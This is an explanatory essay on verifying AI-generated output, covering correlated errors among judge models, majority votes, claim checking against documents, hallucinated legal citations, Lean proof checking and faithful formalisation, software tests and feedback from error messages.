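Neither study establishes why this happens. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human ratings and a common architecture. Or better models may have stopped making the easy, scattered mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for each item's difficulty for the small models, the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed.

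Faulty answer keys may account for some of the correlation. Suppose that two judges each disagree with the key on 8% of items, and that the key itself is wrong on 2%. If both judges answer those 2% correctly and their real mistakes are independent, r is still 0.23. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random faults to the key barely changed r, but they tested this on the small judges, whose own errors greatly outnumbered the faults.

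Shared mistakes also distort the scores models give each other. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In Goel and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5 7B's 41%. The preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

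### Majority votes

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns as the real judges, and their vote was about 94% accurate. The real judges' vote was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, apart from one method that was too unstable to rely on.

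*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When several models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The researchers' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong, because the vote scored well above the 15 models' average of about 75%. The vote also gave models that scored below 60% the same weight as Gemini. And nobody can identify the best model to use instead of a vote without questions whose answers are already known.

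At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues infer that the group "knows" the answer. But each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for that inference.

A panel's vote is sometimes more accurate than any of its members. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its 21 judges, although its 21 votes were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three small models scored 89.61%, just 0.06 points above the best single judge. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that a vote can succeed despite correlated errors if right answers match and wrong ones differ from each other, because the right answer then needs only to be the most common. In the Colombian test,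 the wrong answers mostly matched.

The number of votes required should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which draws on votes from 28 models, shows that when errors are correlated, even a very large committee still makes some mistakes, and the best threshold can change. A missed limit on the footbridge notice could be dangerous, while a needless check takes a few minutes, so one model's objection should be enough to send the notice to a person.

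### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 four-option questions, and each gets 900 right. In the first column below, their errors are independent. In the second, their errors have the frontier judges' correlation of 0.56, and when both models are wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on Helm.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
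|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the models disagree | 187 | 103 |
| First model's errors among these | 97 | 64 |
| Questions on which the models agree | 813 | 897 |
| First model's errors among these | 3 | 36 |

Disagreement between two models is still a good reason to check an answer, even when their errors are correlated. The first model is then wrong on 62% of the questions where they disagree, compared with 10% overall. Correlation reduces the value of agreement much more, because the number of errors the two models agree on rises from 3 to 36.

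Kohli's results show the same asymmetry. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had been independent, a unanimous vote would have been wrong only about once in 5,000. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Checking every disputed item would therefore have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but would have meant reviewing two-thirds of the material. Human annotators also disagreed on many of these items, so the share needing review might be smaller in ordinary use.

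Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent without making it more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five small open judges to six frontier ones and tested them on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. The effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's vote was 91.5% accurate, below the 93.3% of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. The small judges made different errors from the frontier judges, but they made many, averaging only 66% accuracy. On a second dataset, about answer safety, the two groups were closer, with the small judges averaging 65% and the three frontier judges 71%. The mixed panel's vote was more accurate there, at 71.3% against 68.0% for the three frontier judges. Independence seems to help most when the judges are of similar quality.

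All these tests have a fixed set of options, so two different answers can't both be right. In a legal memo, that is true only of individual claims, such as a date, a deadline or the wording of a statute.

To catch omissions, a checker can list every point that appears in any of the models' notices and look each one up in the inspector's record. This will find the limit of ten people even if only one notice mentions it. A majority vote, like a filter on claim scores, will drop the limit if most of the notices leave it out.

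## Checking claims against documents

When two models disagree about the year a footbridge opened, someone can check the inspector's record. The inspector wrote the record without a model's help, so it is less likely than another model's answer to contain the same mistake.

Software can search for relevant documents, a step called retrieval, before or after the model writes. Retrieval before writing gives the model better material but no feedback, because nothing compares the finished text with the documents. The equivalent in control engineering is called feedforward. For example, a controller might measure a draught and turn the heater up by 5 degrees in advance, but not measure whether the room reaches 20 degrees. Similarly, a model can receive the right document and still misreport it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in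 which legal research tools that used retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

Retrieving documents after a model has written a draft can give it useful feedback, if a checker compares each claim with the documents and returns the result to the model. A passage that contradicts a claim is an unusually good error signal because it can also supply the correction. For example, "opened in 1974" shows both that a different opening date in the draft is wrong and what should replace it. But the check makes the draft match the documents even when they are wrong. If an inspector recorded the wrong year, the check will replace a correct year in the draft with the inspector's.

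### From a paragraph to a verdict

Suppose that a model writes this about the footbridge:

> The footbridge opened in 1947 and is popular with school groups. It passed a load test last month, after workers replaced a worn bearing.

In the inspector's record, the year is 1974, and the limit of ten people applies until workers replace the worn bearing, so the repair is still to come. A typical checking system takes five steps, and an error can enter at each:

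1. Split the text into single claims. There are four here: the bridge opened in 1947, it is popular with school groups, it passed a load test last month, and workers replaced a worn bearing before the test. If the system shortens the last claim to "the bridge had a worn bearing", the record will support it and the imaginary repair will go unnoticed.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "It passed a load test last month" needs the name of the bridge and the month. The model that rewrites the claims may fill in the wrong ones. It may also change 1947 to 1974 as it goes, so that the error never reaches the later steps.
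3. Retrieve evidence. The search may return a page about a different footbridge that did open in 1947.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. The record supports the load test, contradicts the date and the repair, and leaves the bridge's popularity open. A careless judge may accept the repair because the record contains the words "workers replace the worn bearing", and overlook the "until" in front of them.
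5. Combine the verdicts. The record supports one claim in four, which gives a score of 25%. A text with 19 supported claims and one false one would score 95%, even if the false claim were that the bridge can hold a crowd.

FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by the share of its claims that a source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (2024) searches Google up to five times for each claim and has a model judge whether the results support it. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) points out that SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page. SAFE can therefore reject a true claim whose evidence is in a footnote or table, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

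A newer system, HallDetect, guards against some of these errors. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, have it copy claims word for word, which prevents silent corrections but may leave an "it" unexplained. It divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, giving up to 31 passages of different lengths. For each passage, a small model estimates the probability E that the passage supports the claim and the probability C that it contradicts it. The claim's score is

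s = (highest E) − (highest C)

where the two highest values can come from different passages. For n claims, the hallucination score of the whole text is

1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

and the system flags the text if this exceeds 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, the text automatically gets the maximum score of 1. One clear contradiction is therefore enough to flag a text, however many true claims surround it.

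Claims that the document neither supports nor contradicts are harder to judge with this formula, because E and C are both low and s is close to zero. If the popularity claim has an E of 0.01 and a C of 0.03, s is −0.02 and the system flags the text. If the two values are swapped, s is 0.02 and the outcome depends on how many other claims the text contains. With three other claims that each score 0.9, the text's hallucination score is 0.65, which is still above the threshold. With nineteen, the hallucination score is 0.26 and the text passes. HallDetect beat methods that need similarly little compute on three of four benchmarks, all with small models.

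### When splitting helps

A single claim is easier to check than a paragraph, but earlier studies disagreed about whether splitting a text into claims helps verification. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to whether each small claim comes with its own evidence and whether the verdicts on the small claims are reliable.

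They took 399 complex rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news, each with news articles from the days around the event, and split them into 1,169 smaller claims. Annotators marked each small claim as true, false or unverified and picked out the sentences that justified the label. A 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. The scores below are F1, averaged over true and false rumours:

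| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and its articles | 0.56 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, and the full articles repeated for each | 0.59 |
| Small claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.63 |
| Small claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.55 |
| Small claims with Qwen3's verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.60 |
| Small claims with Qwen3's verdicts, and the full articles repeated for each | 0.43 |

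Splitting claims brought a clear gain only with both matched evidence and correct verdicts, which no working system can guarantee. With Qwen3's own verdicts, most of the result depended on the evidence. Those two rows come from a smaller test set, so they can only be roughly compared with the others. On a second collection of claims, splitting without matched evidence or verdicts lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

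Qwen3 judged the small claims poorly. It identified 31% of the false ones, and only 28% of the claims it called false were false. Akhter and colleagues' figures give little support to their recommendation that checkers answer "unverified" when in doubt. A second checker gave that answer about twice as often as Qwen3, but it recognised only 4% of the false claims, and its verdicts led to no better judgements of the whole rumours. A stronger model might do better at every step, but a system that splits a memo into forty claims and gives the judge the same documents for each one may still do worse than a system that does not split the memo.

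### Four questions about a citation

A citation tells a reader where to look, and a checker who follows it has four things to find out. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts the legal mistakes of AI systems in nearly the same way, according to what catches them:

| Question | Example from law | What catches the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A made-up case | A free database lookup |
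| Does it support the claim? | A real case that does not make the point | A careful reading of the case |
| Is the source right? | A decision that a later court has overturned | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| Is anything important left out? | A strong argument that the brief drops | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

A working link shows only that a page exists, and a matching quotation shows only that the page contains those words. People often assume that a page contains the quotation because the link works, or that the page is correct because the quotation matches.

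Official documents can be wrong too. In October 2026 a US appeals court removed a Mississippi federal judge from a case about limits on teaching diversity in public schools. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a clerk had used an AI tool to draft an order in the case. The order cited an appeals decision that did not exist and quoted passages that were not in the disputed legislation. A lawyer who quoted one of these passages accurately and cited the order correctly would still have been wrong about the law.

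A text can also pass the first three tests and still mislead. Suppose the council's notice reads, "According to the inspector's record, the footbridge passed a load test last month." The record exists, it contains this statement, and the statement is true, but the notice leaves out the limit of ten people.

To find the omission, a checker has to list what a walker needs to know from the record, then see whether each item is in the notice. With a one-page record this takes minutes. A legal brief has no single record to check against. The missing item could be any of a very large number of court decisions, or an argument in an earlier filing. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped strong arguments or conceded points the client did not need to give up.

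### HalluHard

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims attached to them. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims.

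To limit costs, the researchers scored 500 of the conversations and, outside coding, at most five claims per answer. Their judge, an automated system built on a language model, searches for each cited source and reads web pages and PDFs in full where it can. It then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words, and checks whether the source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so a true statement with the wrong source counts too. Coding answers rarely cite anything, so for those the judge looks for software packages and functions that do not exist. If it finds one, the whole answer counts as hallucinated.

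Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. With search, the rate for GPT-5.2 in reasoning mode fell from 53.8% to 38.2%. The effect of search varied by subject. Opus's rates on research and medicine fell from about 85% to just under 30%, but its rate on law fell only from 44.8% to 33.0%, and its rate on coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2's rate on law also rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

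For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report wrong references separately. Subtracting these from all hallucinated claims leaves the claims whose source was real but did not support them:

| Model | Wrong or invented reference | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
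| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the wrong references for both models. It halved the number of cases where a real source didn't support the claim for Opus, but left that number almost unchanged for GPT-5.2. In one of the paper's examples, a model cites a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The SimpleQA paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

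One likely reason for these failures is that many research papers are PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. A model can find a paper's title and abstract through search and then guess at the details. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT-5.2, which tended to cite research papers, so Claude's lower rate probably came partly from choosing sources it could read. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again in a later answer in the same conversation.

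The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand. The judge matched their agreed verdicts 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed, but only 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about support. The work took around ten hours, or about five minutes a claim. At that rate, a memo with 40 cited claims would take more than three hours to check.

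The rates are high partly because the researchers chose obscure topics and asked for detail. On LongFact, an older test about well-documented subjects, GPT-5 models had rates of about 1% without search. More capable models also did better on HalluHard, so the models of late 2026 probably have lower rates. Even then, the benchmark would cover only two of the four questions, because it does not test whether a source is right or whether an answer leaves out something important.

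### Invented cases in court filings

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan, P. Kevin Castel, sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, made invented citations the best-known kind of AI error in law. Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but according to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

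Before an invented case appears in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, an opponent, a clerk or a judge has to look up the citation and find nothing, and the court has to mention this in a decision. Charlotin then has to find the decision, which he does through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. He says that, with a few exceptions, he includes only cases in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The count is therefore a minimum, since it leaves out invented cases that nobody looked up.

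The quarterly figures fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right about the trend, but some of the fall could be due to delays in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. He probably found many of the other 254 later, and the recent quarters may grow in the same way. The count would also fall if models misread real cases instead of inventing them, because courts would notice fewer of the errors.

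The mix of errors that courts notice differs from the mix found in HalluHard. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresentations of real cases and 20% false quotations. In HalluHard, unsupported content was far more common than wrong references in every field, including law. People who write court filings use different tools and ask different questions, which may account for some of the difference. But the difference is also what one would expect if courts catch most of the invented cases they look up and few of the misread ones.

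Checking whether a cited case exists is easy because courts publish and number their decisions. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's article, runs a service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. The collection is so large that a missing case is good evidence of an invented one, although some real decisions may be missing too. In most other fields a failed search proves little, because there is no complete list to search. The checker should also confirm that the case name matches the citation, because an invented case can carry the volume and page number of a real one.

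A lookup can't show whether a real case supports the point it is cited for. Suppose a brief accurately quotes a sentence from a 40-page decision, but the sentence comes from a dissenting judge. A text search would find every word, even though the court decided the opposite. To catch the error, someone has to read enough of the decision to know who wrote the passage and what the majority held, then do the same for every other case in the brief. A language model can do some of this reading, but HalluHard's judge was least reliable on this kind of question.

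One court system now requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. A lawyer can use a free tool to confirm in minutes that the authorities exist, but checking that they are accurately cited takes hours of reading. Neither check requires searching for cases that the brief should have cited but did not.

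## Checking by proof, execution and experiment

A checker who relies on a document inherits its mistakes, but for some tasks a calculation can replace the document. Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633. Trying each prime number in turn would fail 23 times before reaching 89, while confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. For numbers with hundreds of digits, the multiplication still takes a split second, but finding the factors is practically impossible. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that the security of the internet depends on this difference.

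A model that is usually wrong can still be useful if its answers can be checked quickly and reliably. If a model finds a number's factors in only 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one of 500 attempts is right. Multiplying the factors proposed in each attempt shows which answers are correct.

### When checking is cheap

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. One of his examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is sudoku, which is slow to solve but quick to check. A program checks that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once, and that the printed clues are unchanged. If it didn't check the clues, it would accept the same completed grid as the solution to every sudoku.

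For some tasks, checking an answer takes as much work as producing it, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a maths competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming exercise. Both are hard to prepare, but this only has to be done once, and every later answer is then easy to check.

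Wei proposes a "verifier's law", under which AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He argues that training is easiest when people agree on what a good solution is, and when the check is fast, can run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely and can rank solutions. His evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular, so there are few such benchmarks for AI to fail. Results in mathematics from 2026 are better evidence for the law.

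Most mathematical problems have no quick check like the multiplication above. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, the vast majority require a proof of a general statement, so a program has no single object, such as a pair of factors, to test. A person has to read the proof, which can take months. If the proof is written in a formal language, a program can check every step instead.

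### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
  ⟨n, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for every natural number n, there is a k such that n + n = 2k, which means that doubling a whole number gives an even number. The second line proves this by using n as the k and calling a built-in procedure, omega, to show that n + n = 2n. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. If the second line used n + 1 instead, Lean would reject the proof.

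The kernel's result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how confident they were. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days in August 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. They also formalised the proof, and the Lean community verified it, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

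A reader still has to check the proof for missing steps and added axioms, because Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a step and add new axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the Fermat proof contains no such placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A tool called comparator automates this kind of check. Its project page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, explains that the theorem's statement goes in a separate file and that the tool replays the proof through the kernel to confirm that it proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms.

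The statement itself still has to be checked. There is little risk of misstating Fermat's Last Theorem, because it uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, and anyone who knows the notation can compare it with the textbook version. Most research problems depend on many more definitions, and a mistake in any of them can change what the theorem means.

### True theorems that miss the point

Google DeepMind and outside contributors maintain *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 Lean statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports that contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended problem. In at least 83% of these, the original wording was accurate and explicit, and the error came from translating it into Lean.

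*h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives an example from the collection, Erdős Problem 507, which concerns the smallest triangle formed by any three of a set of points. The Lean version allowed the same point to serve as two corners, which gives an area of zero, so the smallest area could never be above zero. It also allowed negative areas. A proof of this statement would be valid but leave the geometric problem open.

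The maintainers look for such errors in two main ways. They ask contributors to prove simple facts about each new definition, and these small tests and supporting facts now make up 36% of the collection. They also run AI provers on the statements. When a prover settles a supposedly hard problem, it is usually because the statement contains a mistake.

Even after a proof is found, it can be hard to tell whether it answers the original question. An AI system called Aristotle proved the Lean version of Erdős Problem 124. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) says Aristotle exploited a formulation weaker than Erdős intended, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement had an unintended extra assumption, which the proof didn't use. They may both be right, since removing one mistake from a statement can leave another in place.

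It helps to agree on the statement before anyone has a proof to defend. The collection already contained a formal version of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, when mathematicians heard of a counterexample in 2026. A Lean proof against that version confirmed the result.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has at most three parts, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false". Checking one choice is quick, but n variables allow 2ⁿ choices. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in running time. More exactly, for some constant c above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem in time 2ᶜⁿ multiplied by a fixed power of the problem's length.

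On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. On 28 October, Lance Fortnow called the refutation the week's big news in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026).

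A small change in wording would have made the theorem worthless. Refuting the hypothesis requires showing that for every c above zero, some algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem within the time limit. Suppose the formal statement had instead been that for every 3-SAT problem, some algorithm solves it within the limit. That is trivially true, because the answer to any one problem is yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" solves it immediately. Lean would also accept a proof of that statement.

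Even the correct statement has two versions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) explains that the original hypothesis can be refuted with a different algorithm for each c, whereas refuting the second version requires a single algorithm whose exponent becomes a vanishing fraction of n. The October algorithms meet this stricter requirement, so they refute both.

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker time limit than its paper does, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The weaker limit still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, but the paper's limit has not been machine-checked.

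A proof can also be correct and still not give a reader what they hoped for. Someone who runs scheduling software might expect the refutation to speed it up. Anthropic's algorithm takes a time of 2 to the power of a multiple of

n × (log log n)/√(log n)

If we ignore the multiple and use base-2 logarithms, the fraction falls to one half only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimated the problem size at which the proved limit beats the best known methods. Even after improvements to the algorithm, and for counting solutions to problems with only as many conditions as variables, that size was about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Both companies' papers state that nobody should expect to run their algorithms.

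Hundreds if not thousands of other results also relied on the hypothesis, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). They show that if the hypothesis is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm. Their proofs remain valid, and Lean could have accepted every one, but they no longer show that the other problems are hard. The paper shows how to rebuild such results on a weaker hypothesis that is still plausible.

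A formal proof can also be conditional. In May 2026, the company Logical Intelligence formalised an AI-written paper containing a counterexample to a conjecture of Erdős. According to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the company had formalised the claim that a deep theorem of number theory implies the counterexample. Without a formal proof of that theorem, the counterexample itself remained unchecked.

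### Translating into Lean

A model that writes a paper and its Lean version together has a further way to go wrong, because the Lean proof may use a different argument from the paper's. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tried this with a simple claim, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

They wrote a proof that factorised the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The claim is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the Lean proof does not confirm the written one.

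The researchers found similar differences in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. This does not put the main result in doubt. *Formal Conjectures* notes that OpenAI's formal statement is the one already in its collection, apart from technical changes such as notation, and Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But a mathematician might borrow the four-derivative bound from the paper, wrongly believing that Lean has checked it.

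Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their proof concerns worst-case texts, so we can infer little from it about how often a system fails on a textbook.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured this on 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation counted as accepted if it compiled, meaning that Lean could read it as a well-formed statement, and language models judged that it matched the original. The researchers then looked for real translation errors among the rejected ones:

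| System | Compiled | Accepted | Real errors among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 7 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% | 54 of 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 3 of 29 |

People labelled the errors in the second row. Two language models labelled those in the other rows, and they missed about one error in six on translations that people had also labelled. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations from the two newest models, so those models' full error rates are unknown, but most of the remaining rejections seem to be false alarms. This is the base-rate effect again, because the translators now rarely make errors.

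One of the faulty translations was of the textbook's statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library assigns an "inverse" of zero to matrices that have no inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false. Three human reviewers rated the translation's faithfulness 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

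Error messages from Lean helped GPT-5.2 produce much more code that compiled, but a smaller share of that code had the right meaning. When the model had no other tools, the messages raised the number of compiling translations from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 45 of the 54 and 127 of the 203, so the number that compiled but failed their test rose from 9 to 76. The messages show only whether the code is well formed, and a model can often remove the errors by changing the statement.

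Unfaithful translation is a particular problem when the purpose is to find mistakes. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, stopped the translation from compiling, and the system silently corrected the slip before the step could be checked.

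### Tests as partial specifications

Most software has no proof of correctness. Programmers instead run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose the council installs a gate at the footbridge, and a model writes the program that decides whether an arriving group may cross. The programmer supplies two tests:

- With nobody on the bridge, a group of 10 may cross.
- With nobody on the bridge, a group of 11 may not.

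A program that admits any group of ten or fewer passes both tests. If eight people are already on the bridge and five more arrive, it will let them on, putting 13 people on a bridge that should carry at most ten. The tests specify what should happen in only two situations.

More tests would help, but they can rarely cover every input. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. A proof in Lean can cover all of them, but it still needs a specification, which can be wrong. Someone could validly prove that the gate program admits exactly the groups of ten or fewer, and the bridge would still be overloaded.

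The people who maintain a program may also have good reasons to reject code that passes every test. If the gate's code repeats the limit of 10 in six places, the gate works today, but a programmer may update only five of them when the council raises the limit. Tests of the gate's behaviour can't detect the repetition until it causes a failure.

Tests also stop providing feedback once the code passes them, even if it still contains errors. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, gave a small Qwen model 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test and a full set of hidden ones. The model's first answer to each task passed the visible test, but one answer failed a hidden test. Because the visible test had passed, the harness reported no failure and the model had no chance to fix the error. This illustrates the problem, but 15 tasks are too few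 to estimate how common it is.

### What an error message should contain

When a check does fail, the next attempt depends on what the model learns from it. Ray and Goyal's main experiment tested this with their harness, VeriHarness, on 50 short text adventures. In each game, the model had to write a plan of up to four commands, such as "go east" and "take spork". The game ran the plan, and if a command was impossible, the harness returned an error message and the model tried again, up to four attempts in all. The researchers compared four kinds of message:

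| Content of the error message | Games won by Qwen (14 billion parameters) | Games won by Llama (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The original rejection | 14 | 8 |
| The position and text of the bad command, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands that would have been possible, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus the possible commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all the difference came from listing the possible commands, and the format hardly mattered. Pointing out the bad command added little, partly because the original rejection already gave its position. More attempts didn't make up for a poor message. In a subset of 15 games, neither model won more games with eight attempts than with four when it saw only the original rejection.

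The original rejection shows that there is an error, and the list of possible commands suggests how to correct it. The list also reveals part of the answer. In a game with three rooms and a two-step quest, the winning command may well be among the 12 listed, so some of the gain may come from choosing from the list rather than from understanding the mistake.

A compiler can sometimes provide a similar list, such as the functions in a library, but no program can list the acceptable ways to finish a legal argument. Ray and Goyal recommend that a validator report the alternatives when it can list them, and otherwise only the information it has. For the gate program, "8 on the bridge, 5 arriving: expected no, got yes" is far more useful than "test failed".

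### Experiments and simulations

Programs can also check answers to some scientific questions. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check, in which an AI system proposes solutions and a program scores them. One example is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a given size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement exactly, so the system can try many of them.

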